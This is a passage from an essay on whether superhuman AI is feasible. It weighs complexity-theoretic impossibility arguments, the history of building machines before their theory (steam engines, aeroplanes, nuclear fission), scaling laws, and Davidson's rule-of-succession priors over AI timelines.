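"Infeasible" here means intractable, in the sense computer scientists use. They call a problem of size n tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³. When n is 100, n³ is a million steps, which a computer doing a billion steps a second finishes in a thousandth of a second. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps would take the same computer about 40 trillion years.

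Many problems have solutions that are easy to check but seem hard to find. Quanta Magazine (2023) uses sudoku as an example, since anyone can check a completed grid quickly but may have to try many possibilities to complete one. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no tractable method can solve an NP-hard problem, but nobody has proved it.

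Van Rooij and colleagues prove their theorem by reduction, showing that a quick solution to one problem would give a quick solution to another, Perfect-vs-Chance, that is thought to have none. The input to Perfect-vs-Chance is a collection of pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n binary digits and y is a single binary digit. It is guaranteed that either some efficient program of at most a given size always predicts y from x, or no program of that size does noticeably better than guessing, and the task is to determine which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard.

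Now suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Give the method pairs from the puzzle, treating each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour.
2. Test the program that it produces on new pairs.
3. Repeat this a reasonable number of times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats guessing, answer that a perfect predictor exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

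This would almost always give the right answer, and quickly. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, no such learning method can exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that attempts to scale up to human-level situations will consume astronomical resources, and that AI systems produced in the next few decades will be "decoys" that fail to match human behaviour even approximately. They argue that the same conclusion applies to models of individual abilities such as language and perception, because engineers who could build those models separately and combine them easily would have a fast way to build the whole system.

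### Guerzhoy's reply

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto argues that the reduction goes wrong when it gives the learning method pairs from the puzzle. Dr Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, whereas the pairs in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow almost any pattern. A method could therefore succeed on human behaviour even if it failed on the puzzle.

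The proof does work if D can be any distribution that a computer could quickly sample from. But then it shows only that no fast method can learn every simple function from examples, which computer scientists have known in outline since the 1980s. To reach their stated conclusion, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that no fast method can learn human behaviour in particular.

Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would rule out things people have already done. The proof doesn't depend on the examples being human behaviour, so they could also be photographs and labels from ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to test image recognition. It would then show that no computer can feasibly learn to label those photographs, or even to tell dark pictures from bright ones, but a neural network learned to label the photographs in 2012.

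Complexity theorists call van Rooij and colleagues' result a worst-case one. It means that any fast method fails on some distribution, which may have nothing to do with people. Guerzhoy compares this with the problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, which is intractable in general but easy when each condition mentions only two variables. A forum post, *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic*, describes a similar pattern in biology. Predicting how an arbitrary protein will fold may be intractable, but evolution has kept proteins that fold reliably, which the post calls "a tractable island inside an intractable ocean". The post adds that finding a method that works for these proteins may still take an enormous amount of computation.

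Human behaviour is also highly structured. People playing chess make legal moves, and people writing English mostly follow its grammar. Engineers use such structure when they design learning methods. For instance, the network that succeeded on ImageNet was convolutional, which means it applies the same small pattern detectors to every part of a picture. As with the no free lunch theorems, we can infer little about a method designed for one kind of data from a result about nearly all imaginable data.

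One could try to repair the proof using van Rooij and colleagues' claim that a person with pen and paper can in principle compute anything a computer can. Records of human behaviour might then include the results of calculations that no method could learn to imitate. Guerzhoy doubts that people carry out arbitrary calculations, and adds that when they do, they leave written steps that a machine could learn from. Without those steps, the task can become unfair. For example, no machine could learn to predict messages that someone has encrypted with a secret random key, but neither could another person.

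Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have answered it in print. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij had earlier treated it as significant that the proof covers only distributions a computer can quickly sample from, but a computer can also quickly produce strings that no person would write. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site about language and literature, described one of her talks and included the proviso that the theorem holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models", and choosing a network suited to photographs is such an assumption.

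Guerzhoy has shown that it is still an open question whether machines can learn to behave like people. None of this shows that they can, and he doesn't claim that it does.

Even a sound version of the proof would not rule out superhuman AI, because Dr Ingenia's program succeeds only when it does something a person might do. A brilliant chess move that no person would play would count as a failure. A superhuman AI has to get better results than people, but it doesn't have to get them in a human way.

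### What an impossibility result would need

A successful proof would need a precise definition of what it rules out. Mathematicians could prove that nobody can trisect every angle because they had defined "angle", "trisect" and the permitted tools. Nobody has defined "human-like behaviour" or an "adequate model" of a brain as precisely. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, suggests one candidate, a system that produces language that experts could never distinguish from a person's in any context. He concedes that not every sceptic would accept it, and turning it into mathematics would be hard.

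The proof would also need assumptions that match the world and the machines that people might build. Van Rooij and colleagues allow any learning method but also almost any data, while Landgrebe and Smith's equations describe a program that learns from one set of examples and then works without further learning or help. A general result would have to cover machines that keep learning, run experiments and ask for help. As Guerzhoy notes, whether a machine can learn from experience depends on how regular the universe is, so a claim that it can't needs evidence about our universe.

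Finally, the proof must not rule out brains. Children learn much of what they can do, and *The New Associationism* (2026) argues that their learning task is recognisably similar to that of AI systems, which also learn to use language, play chess and identify new objects. A child who grows up in Japan comes to talk and behave much like the people around her. If no method could learn human behaviour from examples in a feasible time, it would be hard to explain how she does it. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that evolution gave her a brain already suited to the task. But then the task is tractable for a learner with the right starting point, and they would have to explain why engineers could never give a machine such a starting point.

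Guerzhoy also argues from evolution that if no physical process could feasibly produce something with human-level language, then people exist only through an astronomically unlikely accident. He finds it easier to doubt the standard belief that NP-hard problems are intractable than to accept this. His argument is weaker against van Rooij and colleagues' exact claim, because Dr Ingenia has to reproduce human behaviour, whereas evolution only had to produce something that survived. But the makers of a superhuman AI don't have to reproduce human behaviour either.

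A narrower proof might be easier to find. Guerzhoy sorted the best-known arguments against language models and found that many amount to the claim that a suitable program exists but a model could not learn it from a feasible amount of data. Someone might prove this for a system that learns only from text, which would rule out one way of building a general AI but not the others. Guerzhoy thinks that if anyone ever demonstrates a system with human-level language, it will probably happen before anyone proves that such a system is possible.

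## Steam engines, aeroplanes and neural networks before their theories

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and told the audience that machine learning had become alchemy. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reports that he granted alchemy had worked up to a point. Alchemists discovered medicines and ways of making glass, but they also believed they could turn base metals into gold. Rahimi worried that researchers often couldn't explain why their methods worked, although people were beginning to rely on them in healthcare and public debate.

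Yann LeCun, the head of AI research at Facebook, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions have "almost always preceded the theoretical understanding", and listed the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer as examples. He also pointed out that researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite good results, because nobody could guarantee that training them would work.

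Rahimi, in *Response to Yann LeCun*, answered that "math for math's sake won't help". He wanted simple experiments and theorems that experts could use to teach newcomers, who heard about entire models but never about small building blocks. He agreed that alchemical methods speed up research. LeCun doubted that simple theorems about neural networks exist, and compared the difficulty to the motion of three bodies under gravity, which has no general formula. Hutson reports in *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?* that Rahimi and his collaborators published examples of the alchemy problem and suggested remedies in 2018.

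If LeCun is right about history, the lack of a design theory is a poor reason to think that nobody can build a general AI. Some of his examples are weak, however, and the steam engine and the aeroplane are better tests. Radio came before information theory, but James Clerk Maxwell's equations had predicted radio waves some twenty years before Heinrich Hertz produced any. Alan Turing also described a universal computer before anyone had built an electronic one.

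### Steam engines

Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Devon, built his first successful engine in 1712 to pump water out of a coal mine. Steam filled a cylinder below a piston, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and the atmosphere pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum.

Newcomen had no theory of heat, but some of the science he needed already existed. Evangelista Torricelli had shown in the 1640s that the atmosphere exerts pressure, and Denis Papin had described a small piston that worked by condensing steam in 1690. Historians disagree about how much of this Newcomen knew.

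Engineers rated engines by their "duty", the pounds of water an engine could raise by one foot for each bushel of coal. Burning a bushel, about 40 kilograms, releases roughly a billion foot-pounds, so a duty of 10 million means an efficiency of about 1 per cent.

| Engine | Duty | Approximate efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomen engines around Newcastle, average in 1769 | 5.6 million | 0.6 per cent |
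| John Smeaton's improved Newcomen engine, 1770s | 9.5 million | 1 per cent |
| James Watt's engines, late 1770s | About 20 million | 2 per cent |
| The best engine in Cornwall, 1835 | 125 million | 12 per cent |

Smeaton got his improvement by measuring existing engines and adjusting their proportions. Watt, an instrument maker at Glasgow University, worked out while repairing a model engine in the 1760s that the design wasted most of the steam on reheating the cylinder after each jet of cold water. He condensed the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder stayed hot. His friend Joseph Black had discovered that steam carries a large amount of latent heat, which explained some of Watt's measurements, but Watt later said that Black's theory had not suggested the invention.

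The French engineer Sadi Carnot asked in 1824 whether there was any limit to such improvements. He imagined a perfect engine that could also run backwards, using work to carry heat from a cold place to a hot one. His argument went as follows:

1. Suppose some other engine could get more work out of the same flow of heat.
2. It could drive the perfect engine backwards, which would return all the heat to where it started.
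3. Some work would be left over, although nothing had changed.
4. That would be perpetual motion, so no such engine can exist.

In modern terms, the greatest possible efficiency is:

η = 1 − T_c / T_h

Here T_h is the temperature at which the engine takes in heat and T_c is the temperature at which it gives heat out, both in kelvin. An engine that takes in heat at 373 K, the boiling point of water, and gives it out at 293 K, the temperature of a mild day, can convert at most about 21 per cent of the heat into work. The limit is the same whether the engine runs on steam or on alcohol vapour, which some inventors had tried. Taking in heat at 453 K would raise the limit to 35 per cent.

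Carnot wrongly believed that heat was a fluid, and physicists corrected his theory around 1850. Few engineers read his book when it appeared. Cornish engineers had already turned to hotter, high-pressure steam because it saved coal. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* uses this history to argue that practical knowledge can lead to theory. LeCun is right about steam, because people built useful engines for more than a century before anyone had a theory of how efficient an engine could be.

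### Aeroplanes

In 1903 physicists had equations for the flow of air but could not solve them for a wing, and simpler theories gave bad answers. One theory ignored air's viscosity and implied that a body moving steadily through air would meet no resistance. Another, derived from Newton, made the force on a flat plate proportional to the square of the sine of its angle to the wind. At 5 degrees, that gives less than a tenth of the force given by simple proportion to the sine, which experiments had shown was much closer to the truth.

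Wilbur and Orville Wright, who made bicycles in Ohio, used a practical formula instead:

L = k × V² × S × C

L is the lift in pounds, V the speed of the air in miles an hour, S the area of the wing in square feet, and C a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. The Wrights took values of C from Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer who made about two thousand glides before a crash killed him in 1896. The constant k was named after John Smeaton, who also improved Newcomen's engine, and reference books gave its value as 0.005.

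The Wrights' 1901 glider produced far less lift than they had calculated. One cause was the accepted value of k, the air-pressure constant in the lift equation. That value was 0.005, but the Wrights found from their own measurements that k was about 0.0033. For a wing of 290 square feet in a 20 mph wind, with a lift coefficient of 0.5, the old value gives a lift of 290 pounds, enough to carry the glider and its pilot, which together weighed about 240 pounds. The new value gives only 191 pounds.

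That autumn they built a wind tunnel six feet long, with balances made from bicycle spokes and hacksaw blades, and tested up to two hundred small wings. They found that long, narrow wings did better than short, broad ones and designed their next glider accordingly. No one had a good theory of propellers either, so they treated a propeller as a wing moving in a circle and calculated its shape from the tunnel data. They had also worked out, partly by watching birds, how to twist the wings to keep the machine level. On 17 December 1903 their powered aeroplane made four flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds.

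Many educated people had thought powered flight impossible or very remote. The astronomer Simon Newcomb wrote in 1901 that carrying even one man at will would take "some new metal or some new force". He also argued that doubling a machine's dimensions gives it four times the wing area but eight times the weight. This is correct, but lift also depends on speed, and in the Wrights' formula flying 1.4 times as fast doubles the lift, which makes up the difference. In October 1903, ten weeks before the Wrights flew, Samuel Langley's government-funded aircraft fell into the Potomac, and the *New York Times* then suggested that mathematicians and mechanics might need one million to ten million years to build a flying machine.

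Martin Kutta and Nikolai Zhukovsky explained lift satisfactorily between 1902 and 1906, and in 1918 Ludwig Prandtl published a theory that let designers calculate the lift of a whole wing. The aeroplane therefore preceded the theory that engineers now use to design one, as LeCun claimed. But the Wrights relied on simple wind-tunnel experiments on small parts of the problem, rather than trying one aeroplane after another until something flew. Those experiments and Watt's measurements on a model engine were much like the ones Rahimi asked for, so the history supports him at least as well as it supports LeCun.

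### Whether AI is a different case

VentureBeat reported in 2023 that Thomas Krendl Gilbert, a machine ethicist, objected to LeCun's history. Gilbert argued that earlier engineers built on natural science whose mechanisms they understood. He gave the example of dam builders, who know what it will take to hold back a river because theory describes how water behaves. He said large language models are too big for anyone to know how to study scientifically.

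Newcomen could have known about air pressure and the Wrights had a formula for lift, as Gilbert rightly says, but neither Newcomen nor the Wrights had a theory of the process their machines depended on. People also built dams and ships for thousands of years before the equations of fluid flow existed, and Quanta Magazine gives ships as an example of engineering by experience alone.

A more important difference is that Newcomen and the Wrights could measure their progress. A pump was better if it raised more water with the same coal, and a balance could measure a wing's lift. AI developers have many tests, but no agreed measure of general intelligence.

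LeCun's list also leaves out the failures. Alchemists spent centuries trying to make gold by chemistry, which cannot be done, and their success with medicines and glass did not mean they were close to making gold. Inventors built perpetual motion machines without a theory, and none worked. Steam engines and aeroplanes show that people can sometimes build a machine before they have a theory of it, but not how often this happens or that general intelligence will be another such case.

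### Deutsch's skyscrapers and Brooks's Moon

David Deutsch thinks AGI is possible but that, unlike the steam engine, it will not come before its theory. In a 2012 essay, quoted in exde601e's *Aeon Magazine* (2014), he wrote that trying to create an AGI without understanding in detail how it works would be "like expecting skyscrapers to learn to fly if we build them tall enough". In the abridged version from Oxford Martin School, he wrote that the field had made no progress at all in sixty years and that what it lacked was philosophy. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, a summary of one of his talks, includes the claim that progress in AI is not progress in AGI.

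Deutsch's main argument is about creating new explanations, which he considers the mark of a general intelligence. A programmer who wants a program to convert temperatures can say in advance which outputs are correct, but nobody can do this for a program meant to explain dark matter (the unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravity), because listing the acceptable explanations would mean having already found them. Deutsch concluded that only a program with the right inner workings could create such explanations, and that programmers can't write one without knowing what those workings are.

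In the forum thread *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, one reader of the essay pointed out that a program could generate hypotheses and check them against the existing data without anyone knowing the right one beforehand. Another replied that trying every hypothesis would be hopelessly slow, as it would be in the game of Go. Both are right, so a builder who has a test for good answers doesn't need a list of them, but does need a search that finishes in a reasonable time.

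In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, written around 2020, the roboticist Rodney Brooks compared human-level intelligence to the Moon and deep learning to the engine that made powered flight possible. He thought deep learning would change the world as aeroplanes did, but that no improvement to a winged aircraft would ever get it to the Moon. That took rockets, which work on different principles. He expected human-level AI to stay out of reach for a very long time.

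He added that nobody knows how deep "our gravity well" is. On a planet as dense as the Earth, the speed needed for a low orbit grows in proportion to the planet's diameter. With an exhaust speed of 4 kilometres a second, Tsiolkovsky's equation gives these results:

| Planet's diameter | Speed for low orbit | Fuelled weight compared with empty weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth's | 7.9 km/s | 7 times |
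| Twice the Earth's | 15.8 km/s | 52 times |
| Four times the Earth's | 31.6 km/s | About 2,700 times |

Chemical rockets are practical on Earth but might never reach orbit from a planet four times as wide. Brooks pointed out that nobody could have shown two hundred years ago whether such rockets would get people to the Moon.

The comparison describes well what it is like not to know one's limits, but it is weaker as a reason to think that deep learning will fall short. Aeroplanes can't reach the Moon because wings need air and there is none on the way. Brooks did not identify anything that deep learning needs and will run out of. He admitted that he started with his beliefs and then looked for an analogy to fit them.

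LeCun now takes a position closer to Brooks's. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he says he has no doubt that machines will one day match people in all domains, but that this needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs" and is not a matter of scaling up. This doesn't contradict what he told Rahimi, because a conceptual breakthrough can come before a theory. Watt's separate condenser, for example, came sixty years before Carnot's theory of heat engines.

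### Evolution

Evolution produced human brains without a theory of intelligence. Animals differ slightly, offspring inherit some of the differences, and animals whose brains help them survive and breed leave more offspring. Over hundreds of millions of years, this turned simple nerve nets into brains that can do physics. So a process can produce general intelligence without anyone understanding it, at least if it has enough time.

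Deutsch argued that to evolve an AGI inside a computer, programmers would need a program to judge how intelligent each candidate was, and that this program would itself need the ability they were trying to create. A reader in the forum thread replied that natural evolution had produced intelligence without aiming at it. The reader said that survival was the only test, and that other animals made it harder to pass.

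The amount of computation is a bigger problem. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed very roughly 10⁴¹ operations. A billion H100 processors would need about three billion years to perform that many. Evolution's success on Earth also doesn't show that success was likely, because beings who can ask the question will always be on a planet where evolution produced intelligence. Engineers who want to imitate evolution need a much more efficient search.

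### How people train a neural network

Training a neural network is a search of this kind. A network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list the four things that its makers choose: the form of the formula, the data, a measure of error, and a rule for adjusting the weights. The usual rule is:

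θ_new = θ − η × ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights and L for the error, or loss. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, so the rule moves the weights the opposite way, and η sets the step size.

A network might have a single weight, θ, which multiplies its input. The training example has an input of 2 and a correct output of 6, the error is the square of the difference between the network's output and the correct one, and the learning rate η is 0.05. If θ starts at 1, the output is 2 and the error is 16. One step changes θ to 1.8 and cuts the error to 5.76. A second step changes θ to 2.28, and further steps bring it ever closer to the right value, 3, which nobody gave the program.

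Developers train a large language model, which has billions of weights, to predict the next word or piece of a word in an enormous quantity of text. At every step they use the gradient to determine which way to move each weight, whereas random mutation tries changes blindly. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said in 2023 that "what we build is a process which builds the thing", according to VentureBeat.

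This helps answer an old objection to AI. A 2015 post on Conscious Entities argued that no algorithm could recognise things in general, because one must recognise the things a rule applies to before applying it. If that recognition also followed rules, the regress would never end. But the regress can end in something as simple as the brightness of one dot in a picture. By 2015 programmers had trained networks to recognise photographs of a thousand kinds of object without knowing how to write the rules for doing so. The post conceded that general intelligence might be achieved in practice before there was a theory of it.

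Training also partly answers Deutsch's argument, because programmers need only a measure of error, not a description of how the finished program should work. But this depends on whether they can find a suitable measure. LeCun points out that a computer can check a mathematical proof or run a program, but that a person has to judge most other answers.

### What scaling laws predict

Developers can predict one result of training quite well. A scaling law is a measured regularity linking a model's error to its size, data and computing power. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this one to more than 400 language models in 2022:

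L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

- L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it hasn't seen.
- N is the number of parameters.
- D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Their estimate was 1.69.
- A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the measurements: 406, 411, 0.34 and 0.28.

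For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the law gives a loss of about 1.94, which means the model gives the correct next token a probability of 14 per cent, on a geometric average. Using ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data would take about a hundred times as much computing. It would lower the predicted loss to 1.81 and raise the probability to 16 per cent.

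Nobody can work out from these numbers whether the larger model can prove a theorem. Suppose a model has to get all ten steps of a task right. If it gets each step right 80 per cent of the time, it completes the task 11 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent a step it completes the task 35 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent a step, 90 per cent of the time. A steady improvement in each step can therefore look like a sudden new ability. Researchers can remove some of these jumps by scoring each step separately, but *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that performance on tasks remains hard to extrapolate even with carefully chosen scores. The paper's method learns to forecast from the records of earlier training runs, which might give better predictions without explaining them.

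Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 of them. On others it jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse. Small changes in method also mattered. On a test of common-sense questions, performance rose and fell in one team's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's, which used different models and more answer choices per question. Lourie and colleagues drew on only two sets of experiments, and they think better techniques may make the predictions more reliable.

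A model's loss carries some information about its abilities. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they reach the same loss, even if they differ in size and design. But we can't infer from this which abilities a model would have at a loss that no model has yet reached.

### Deep learning theory in 2026

Simon and colleagues are optimistic about theory, but they call current understanding "primitive". They write that researchers still find training methods largely by trial and error and that theory plays little part in everyday practice. They think the mysteries may be deeper now than they were ten or twenty years ago.

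A researcher can record every weight in a neural network at every step of training, which no biologist can do with a brain. But the network is hard to understand, because it has too many weights and they affect one another in too many ways. The Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, offers the tiny networks in its *AlgZoo*, which have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, as hard test cases for anyone who hopes to understand a network completely.

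Simon and colleagues think a theory is nevertheless emerging, and that it will resemble the physics of gases, which predicts pressure and temperature without following each molecule. They point to simplified networks whose training can be calculated exactly, and to results about what happens as networks become infinitely wide. Some of this work already lets developers tune certain settings, such as the step size η, on a small model and carry them over to a large one. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory, defends this way of working against LeCun, who had compared theorists to someone who looks for lost keys only where there is light. It replies that someone trying to understand a terrain can sensibly start with the part that is easiest to see.

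Even a complete theory of this kind might not be a theory of intelligence. It could predict how fast a network learns from its data without showing which data would make the network a good scientist.

### What a missing theory costs

Newcomen and the Wrights lost time and money because they had no theory, but they could still build their machines. Trial and error worked for them because each trial took little time or money. The Wrights could test a new wing in minutes, while training one of the largest AI models takes months and a great deal of money. Developers therefore experiment on small models and use scaling laws to predict how larger ones will perform, so an unreliable scaling law can lead to expensive mistakes.

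An inventor with a good theory can sometimes skip many of the trials. Rudolf Diesel set out in the 1890s to build an engine that came as close as possible to Carnot's limit. He had to give up his original design, but the engine he tested in 1897 turned about 26 per cent of its fuel's energy into work, more than any steam engine of the day.

The lack of a theory is a bigger problem for prediction. Developers have to test a finished model to find out much of what it can do, so a superhuman AI's abilities and limitations might surprise its makers.

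The greatest disadvantage of building without a theory may be not knowing the limits. In the 1770s Watt's engines turned about 2 per cent of the heat in their coal into work. That figure could rise a good deal but could not keep doubling for ever, and nobody could have established this before Carnot. The constant E in a scaling law, which resembles such a limit for AI, comes from fitting a curve and not from a principle, and a reanalysis of the same experiments in 2024 put it at 1.82 instead of 1.69. It is also a limit on predicting text, which nobody knows how to convert into a limit on intelligence. Without a theory of learning comparable to Carnot's theory of heat engines, people can judge how far present methods will go only from their progress so far.

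## Nuclear energy and what past failure shows

Researchers have been trying to build a general AI since 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College founded the field. Some people think current models qualify, but some sceptics see seventy years of failure and infer that nobody will ever build a superhuman one. In 1933 the same reasoning would have correctly ruled out perpetual motion, but it would also have ruled out nuclear power, which was later achieved.

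### Rutherford and Szilard

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke about splitting atoms at a scientific meeting on 11 September 1933. *The Times* reported that he said anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, reprints the report and defends him.

Rutherford knew that nuclei contain a great deal of energy. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had fired protons at lithium in Rutherford's laboratory. Each proton that split a lithium nucleus released about 17 million electronvolts, some seventy times the energy it carried. But protons and nuclei are both positively charged, so they repel each other, and at a quarter of a million volts only about one proton in a billion split a nucleus. The beam therefore used more than ten million times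 as much energy as the reactions released. Rutherford's remark was about "these processes", and it was correct about them.

Shorter reports left out that qualification. In New Zealand, the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) reported that experiments had proved the hope of releasing the atom's energy to be moonshine, although they had shown only that one method was hopeless.

What Rutherford lacked was a reaction that could keep itself going. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, read the report in *The Times* and thought of one while waiting at a London traffic light, according to Hargittai, in *Leo Szilard*. The exact date is uncertain, since Szilard told the story in two versions, as the BBC's *A Point of View* notes. His idea used the neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932. It has no charge, so nuclei do not repel it. Szilard imagined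 an element whose nuclei would release energy and further neutrons whenever a neutron struck them. If k of those neutrons, on average, go on to cause another reaction, then after g generations a single neutron has led to this many reactions in the latest generation:

N = kᵍ

With k = 2, the eightieth generation has about 10²⁴ reactions, roughly the number of nuclei in half a kilogram of uranium. With k = 0.9, the reaction dies out. Nobody has to supply energy for each new neutron, so the waste that made the proton beam impractical as a power source no longer matters.

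Szilard applied for a patent in 1934, but he didn't know which element would work. His first attempts, with beryllium and indium, failed, according to the New World Encyclopedia's *Leó Szilárd*. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* omits these failures when it says the concept worked the first time anyone tried it. Enrico Fermi's team in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and probably split it, but mistook the products for new, heavier elements. Four years later, in December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann identified one product as barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch then worked out that the nucleus had split.

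Fermi's first response to the idea of a chain reaction was "Nuts!" When a colleague pressed him, he put the chance at 10 per cent, according to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On 2 December 1942, Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues started the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, nine years after Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine".

Rutherford may not have believed what he said. According to *Advent calendar #23*, the historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might work and played down the prospect because he feared a terrible weapon. If he did believe it, his case shows that failure with one method is weak evidence about methods nobody has tried.

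### Failures that lasted

In the twelfth century, the Indian mathematician Bhāskara described a wheel that would turn for ever. Inventors have been building versions of it ever since, but none has worked. The reason to expect the next one to fail is the law of conservation of energy, which, unlike a list of past failures, covers designs that nobody has tried yet.

Alchemists tried to turn lead into gold for some fifteen hundred years. A lead nucleus has 82 protons and a gold nucleus has 79, so turning one into the other takes a nuclear reaction. Chemical reactions rearrange only the electrons around a nucleus. Campbell (1998), in *Ernest Rutherford*, calls Rutherford "the world's first successful alchemist" because he changed nitrogen into oxygen. In 2025 physicists at the Large Hadron Collider reported that its collisions had turned lead into about 86 billion gold nuclei over four years,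 with a total mass of 29 trillionths of a gram. The alchemists' long failure was excellent evidence that furnaces and acids couldn't make gold from lead, but it was physically possible all along by other means.

Alex Lewyt, who ran a vacuum cleaner company, predicted in 1955 that nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners would probably arrive within ten years. This example, which Pinker uses, failed for another reason, because the machines would have needed heavy shielding to get power that a wall socket supplies cheaply. Superhuman AI is unlikely to fail for lack of interest, since several companies are trying to build it, but it could still prove too difficult or too expensive.

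Pinker warned Aaronson that imagination is a poor guide, but agreed that it is "notoriously foolish" to declare what a technology will never do. He gave controlled fission and Moon landings as examples. Aaronson accepted that people had imagined too much in some cases and too little in others.

### Why lists of mistaken sceptics mislead

Rutherford often appears on lists of experts who were proved wrong, along with the astronomers who doubted that people would fly. These lists are a biased sample because their compilers start with technologies that exist and look for people who doubted them. They rarely look for doubters who were right, such as those who doubted the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner.

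Suppose experts dismissed a thousand proposed inventions and fifty of them eventually worked. The experts were right 95 per cent of the time, but a list of only their fifty mistakes would make them look wrong every time. Waiting also can't confirm a claim that something will never exist, though a single working machine would refute it.

Lists of successful research have the same problem. Davidson's (2021) report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, collected eleven ambitious goals that scientists and engineers had reached, which took a median of 75 years. His estimate for AI was more cautious, partly because the list left out fields that had failed. He also suggested a fairer test: gather technological predictions from about 1850 to 1920 that seemed crazy at the time and count how many came true.

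### Laplace's rule of succession

Davidson wanted to know how much the failure to build AGI should lower expectations. He began with a problem posed by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. Laplace assumed that the chance is the same every day, and that before the first day every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Under these assumptions, the answer is (N + 1) / (N + 2).

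By the same reasoning, after n failed attempts, the chance that the next one succeeds is 1 / (n + 2). If each year since 1956 counts as one attempt at AGI, seventy years of failure give a 1 in 72 chance of success in the next year.

This rule starts out far too optimistic. Before any attempt it gives a chance of one half, which means that AI researchers had an even chance of success in their first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten years. If each attempt lasted a month instead, the ten-year figure would be 99 per cent. Davidson therefore replaced the half with a first-year chance of 1/m, based on how often comparable projects succeed. After n failed years the chance for the next year is:

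1 / (m + n)

This is the proportion of successes in m imaginary years with one success among them, followed by n real years with none. For m = 300 and n = 70, the seventy years of failure lower the chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, a drop of only about a fifth.

Davidson's central figure of 1 in 300 comes from several rough comparisons. For example, a notable open conjecture in mathematics has about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled each year. He also estimated that technologies that transform work and society arrive less than once every 130 years. He considered all his comparisons weak and thought anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 was reasonable.

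A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which explains the model, objected that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson agrees that a constant yearly chance of success is unrealistic. He also tried a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order, which makes early success very unlikely. If this model and the simple rule gave the same chance of success in the first century, and nobody knew how many steps remained, their yearly chances were within a factor of two of each other after about fifty years.

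Neither version can show whether AGI is possible. Under the simple rule, the chance that n years in a row all fail is:

(1 − 1/m) × (1 − 1/(m+1)) × … × (1 − 1/(m+n−1)) = (m − 1) / (m + n − 1)

Almost everything in the product cancels, because each fraction's numerator equals the denominator of the one before. As n grows, the result shrinks towards zero, so using the rule means assuming that people who keep trying will eventually succeed. Applied to perpetual motion, the rule would imply that repeated attempts will eventually produce a working machine.

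### Allowing for impossibility

To test whether AGI is possible, the calculation has to give impossibility a probability of its own. Suppose someone in 1956 thought it 50 per cent likely that AGI was impossible. If it is impossible, seventy failures are certain. If it is possible, their probability is (m − 1) / (m + 69). By Bayes's theorem, the probability that AGI is impossible is now:

1 / (1 + (m − 1) / (m + 69))

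| Expected chance of success in the first year | Chance of 70 failures if AGI is possible | Belief that AGI is impossible, starting from 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.4 per cent | 98.6 per cent |
| 1 in 50 | 41 per cent | 71 per cent |
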